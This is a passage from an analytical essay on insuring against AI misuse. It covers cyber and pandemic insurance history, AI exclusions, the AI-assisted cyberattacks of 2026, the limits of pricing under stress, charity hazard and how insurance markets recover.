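In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. The exclusion applies to attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. This matters for AI misuse because government hackers are among the attackers a price is least likely to deter. If they used a model to shut down a country's hospitals, the hospitals' insurance might not pay.

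Business-interruption insurance replaces income when a company has to stop work, for example after a fire. The pandemic lockdowns stopped work at far more companies at once than a fire does. In the spring of 2020, the American insurers' trade association, which was opposing bills that would have made insurers pay for these losses, estimated that small businesses were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The whole industry that insures homes, cars and businesses had about $800 billion of capital, so paying even the lower figure would have used it up in little over three months.

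Many insurers believed their policies excluded pandemics. In January 2021 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that many policies covered losses from the Covid-19 closures, while American courts mostly sided with insurers. Insurers then added clearer exclusions for infectious disease. Wimbledon had bought pandemic cover for years and reportedly received more than £100 million when it cancelled in 2020, but its organisers could not buy the same cover for 2021.

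### Risks that insurers saw coming

Trout argues in the appendix to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers do well with "known unknowns", risks they recognise but can't measure precisely, and fail badly with "unknown unknowns", which they never considered. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through the pandemic fairly well, while insurers that covered business interruption took heavy losses. Trout also attributes the cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, because people working from home became easier targets.

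Insurers now talk about AI misuse constantly, but an AI disaster could still surprise them, for example if the losses fell on property policies that don't mention AI. In 2020, cyber insurers knew about both ransomware and pandemics but missed the connection between them. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the ratings agency Moody's warned in September 2026 that cyber risks were creeping into property and casualty policies that had never been priced for them.

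Insurers can also recognise a risk without having the money to pay for it. Trout lists a 2023 estimate that the worst cyber year in 250 would cost American insurers $30 billion. That is more than three years of premiums at the 2025 level.

### Insurers began to leave before any disaster

No AI catastrophe has yet destroyed insurers' capital, but many insurers have already prepared to withdraw cover. The exclusions that American insurers filed in 2025 and 2026 vary considerably in scope. CSIS describes a W. R. Berkley clause that removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could therefore lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

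The Insurance Services Office (ISO) has offered standard exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The two main forms both remove liability coverage for harms such as defamation, and one also removes it for physical injuries. In July the ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. An insurer may file a clause without using it, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. But a company may not notice when its insurer adds an exclusion, because it appears in the fine print of a renewed policy with no separate warning, according to AI Central.

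These exclusions mostly concern companies' liability for the AI they use. A hospital attacked by a criminal with an AI model would normally claim on its cyber policy, and cyber insurers have mostly stayed in the market. Beazley, one of the largest, introduced wording in September to clarify how its policies treat AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). The exclusions would matter more under insured access, because a law requiring deployers to insure against their customers' misuse would make them buy the AI liability cover that insurers are trying to drop.

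John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money when companies buy insurance, so Doyle has an interest in wider cover, but current cover is confusing too. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in policies that don't mention the agents and weren't priced for them. Insurers covered terrorism in much the same way before September 2001.

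If insurers are going to exclude a risk, it is better that they do so before a disaster, while customers can still look for other cover or take more care. Lloyd's took a similar approach to cyber risk, directing its insurers from 2019 to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. CSIS wants state regulators to set a similar deadline for AI, and expects customers who learn of a gap in their cover to ask insurers to fill it.

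### The attacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn moderately tested cyber insurers. Tokio Marine, one of Japan's biggest insurers, received three times as many cyber claims in October as usual, and its rival Sompo received about two and a half times its average for the previous year. Tokio Marine still expected its losses to stay within its plan for the year (Sano, 2026, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*). Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, and a Marsh executive attributed a significant number of them to AI (Insurance Journal, 2026, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*).

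So far, the cyber insurance market looks very different from the insurance market in 2001. Sompo received three times as many enquiries about extra cover as usual, and from December it will offer a service to find weaknesses in customers' systems. Sano adds that Japanese insurers are being selective about which customers they accept. The research firm GlobalData expects cyber premiums worldwide to grow by 10% in 2027, which suggests a growing market rather than a panic.

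Insurers may have coped partly because they cover so little. In 2025, only 8.8% of the owners of small and medium-sized Japanese businesses said they had cyber insurance. A study cited by Hinton found that insurance covers about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyberattacks. If the law required every AI developer or deployer to insure against misuse, insurers would bear a much larger share of the losses.

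Cyber policies often pay for specialists who investigate an attack and restore the victim's systems, but they can't guarantee that a specialist will be available during a wave of attacks. By late October, some specialist firms had no staff to spare. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, describes how a client in Asia reported a breach to the Israeli company Sygnia on 29 October, and Sygnia's Guy Segal realised that the firm had hit its limit.

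Sygnia's experience is also some evidence that each additional attack does more harm as the number of attacks grows, which would favour a hard limit on access over a price.

### Three ways a price fails under stress

**Insurance prices change too late.** Hinton reports CrowdStrike figures showing that attackers took an average of 2.3 years to exploit a software flaw in 2018 and now take about 10 hours. If policies last a year and renew evenly through the calendar, the average customer waits six months for a new price. The forms customers fill in at renewal also go out of date. San Jose (2026) warns in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* that a shift in how ransomware gets into companies could jeopardize the cover they think they have.

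In the pool, the developer that checks its applicants has about $50 million of expected harm a year, or $137,000 a day. Suppose somebody finds a bypass that multiplies the expected harm by a hundred. Over the next ten days, while the premium stays the same, the expected harm totals $137 million, nearly three times what the premium was meant to cover for the whole year.

A provider that charges its users directly can react faster. DeepSeek already changes its token prices by the hour. Before the bypass, the 98,000 users who passed the check could cover the expected harm by paying about $1.40 a day each. Afterwards, they would each have to pay $140 a day. Access is worth about $5.50 a day ($2,000 a year) to the average honest user, so most of them would leave. The two attackers, who hope to gain far more, would stay. Raising the price would therefore be worse than closing the model to everyone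 for a day, because the attack would still go ahead.

In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz. According to CSIS, this made the strait too expensive for shipowners to use, even if they could find willing crews. The same could happen with dangerous AI capabilities if their use required insurance. If insurers stopped offering cover, vetted defenders would lose access along with everyone else, possibly while they were trying to stop an attack.

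The government could instead suspend the insurance requirement, but then users would keep their access and nobody would be responsible for the losses. Or it could make insurers offer cover, as the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act does, which in practice means that the government takes on part of the risk. It would need to choose between these options before a crisis, because insurers can withdraw cover quickly, as they did in 2001 when they gave airlines only seven days' notice.

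People expect the state to pay in a crisis. When a company takes less care beforehand for this reason, economists call it *charity hazard*. It resembles moral hazard in insurance, except that the company pays no premium and signs no contract, so nobody can require precautions in return.

The damage done by expected government aid depends on how much of the loss the developer still expects to pay. In the earlier example, a $30 million check on applicants prevents an average of 0.9 attacks, each of which would cost $500 million. If the developer expects the government to pay everything above the first $25 million, the check saves it only $22.5 million, so it skips the check. If it expects the government to pay only 80% of the excess, it would still owe $120 million per attack. The check would then save it $108 million and be well worth buying.

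The terms of a rescue therefore matter more than whether there is one. But a government that has promised to pay only part of the loss may find it hard to stop there once hospitals are closed and a large developer is close to bankruptcy. The American terrorism insurance programme has clear terms, but CSIS reports a warning from Trout and colleagues that it works as a subsidy and seems to have encouraged carelessness. Leung and colleagues compare six ways of covering the failure of a shared model and rate a government guarantee as the most prone to moral hazard. The same concern applies to the federal backstop CSIS proposes for AI, although developers would pay a large share of the loss first.

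### Insurers come back

Supporters of pricing can reply that insurers recovered from all three shocks. Specialists now model terrorism risk, and prices vary at least by industry. Cyber premiums and losses returned to their earlier levels within a few years, and by the first quarter of 2026 American cyber prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. After Lloyd's excluded major state-backed attacks, some insurers began selling separate cover for cyber war.

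The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect something similar for AI. According to CSIS, they argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as the cyber insurance market did. In an early sign of this, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June.

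Insurance markets can recover slowly and incompletely after a crisis. Private insurers resumed covering terrorism with government backing, and Congress was still renewing the programme 17 years later. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a mature market. Even the quick recovery after the ransomware wave took about four years, from the losses of 2020 to the steady price cuts that began in 2024. That is a long time in AI, since ChatGPT did not exist four years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

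Prices can also fall too far once a crisis has passed. American regulators, in the report that Hinton describes, called the recent market "the inverse of the 2021 hard market", because claims rose by 20% in 2025 while prices fell. Insurers paid out 53% of premiums that year, up from 48.7% but still within the 40% to 60% range that Trout considers normal. The regulators also warned that prices do not yet reflect faster attacks and more capable AI. In September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) suggested that prices might be close to their lowest point. If AI insurance follows the same cycle, developers will pay too little before a disaster, when a higher premium could have made them more careful, and too much afterwards.

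The other reply is that an insurer can raise a price without turning anyone away, while closing access stops everyone. This is true of moderate shocks. If the pool's expected harm tripled, as Tokio Marine's claims did, the daily charge would rise from $1.40 to about $4.20, and many honest users would still find access worth paying for. A security company would probably prefer that to losing the model for nineteen days. The reply fails only when the risk rises so much that almost no honest user would pay the new price. O'Hare was still offered cover after September 2001, but for a fifth of the old amount at 55 times the old annual premium.

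A different kind of insurer might avoid some of this. The pool that insures American nuclear plants has no competitors, so it can recover a very large loss from many years of later premiums without losing customers. A mutual owned by AI developers could do the same if the law required them all to belong. It would still have to survive the first big loss. The nuclear pool has managed that partly by limiting what it covers, and its maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation.
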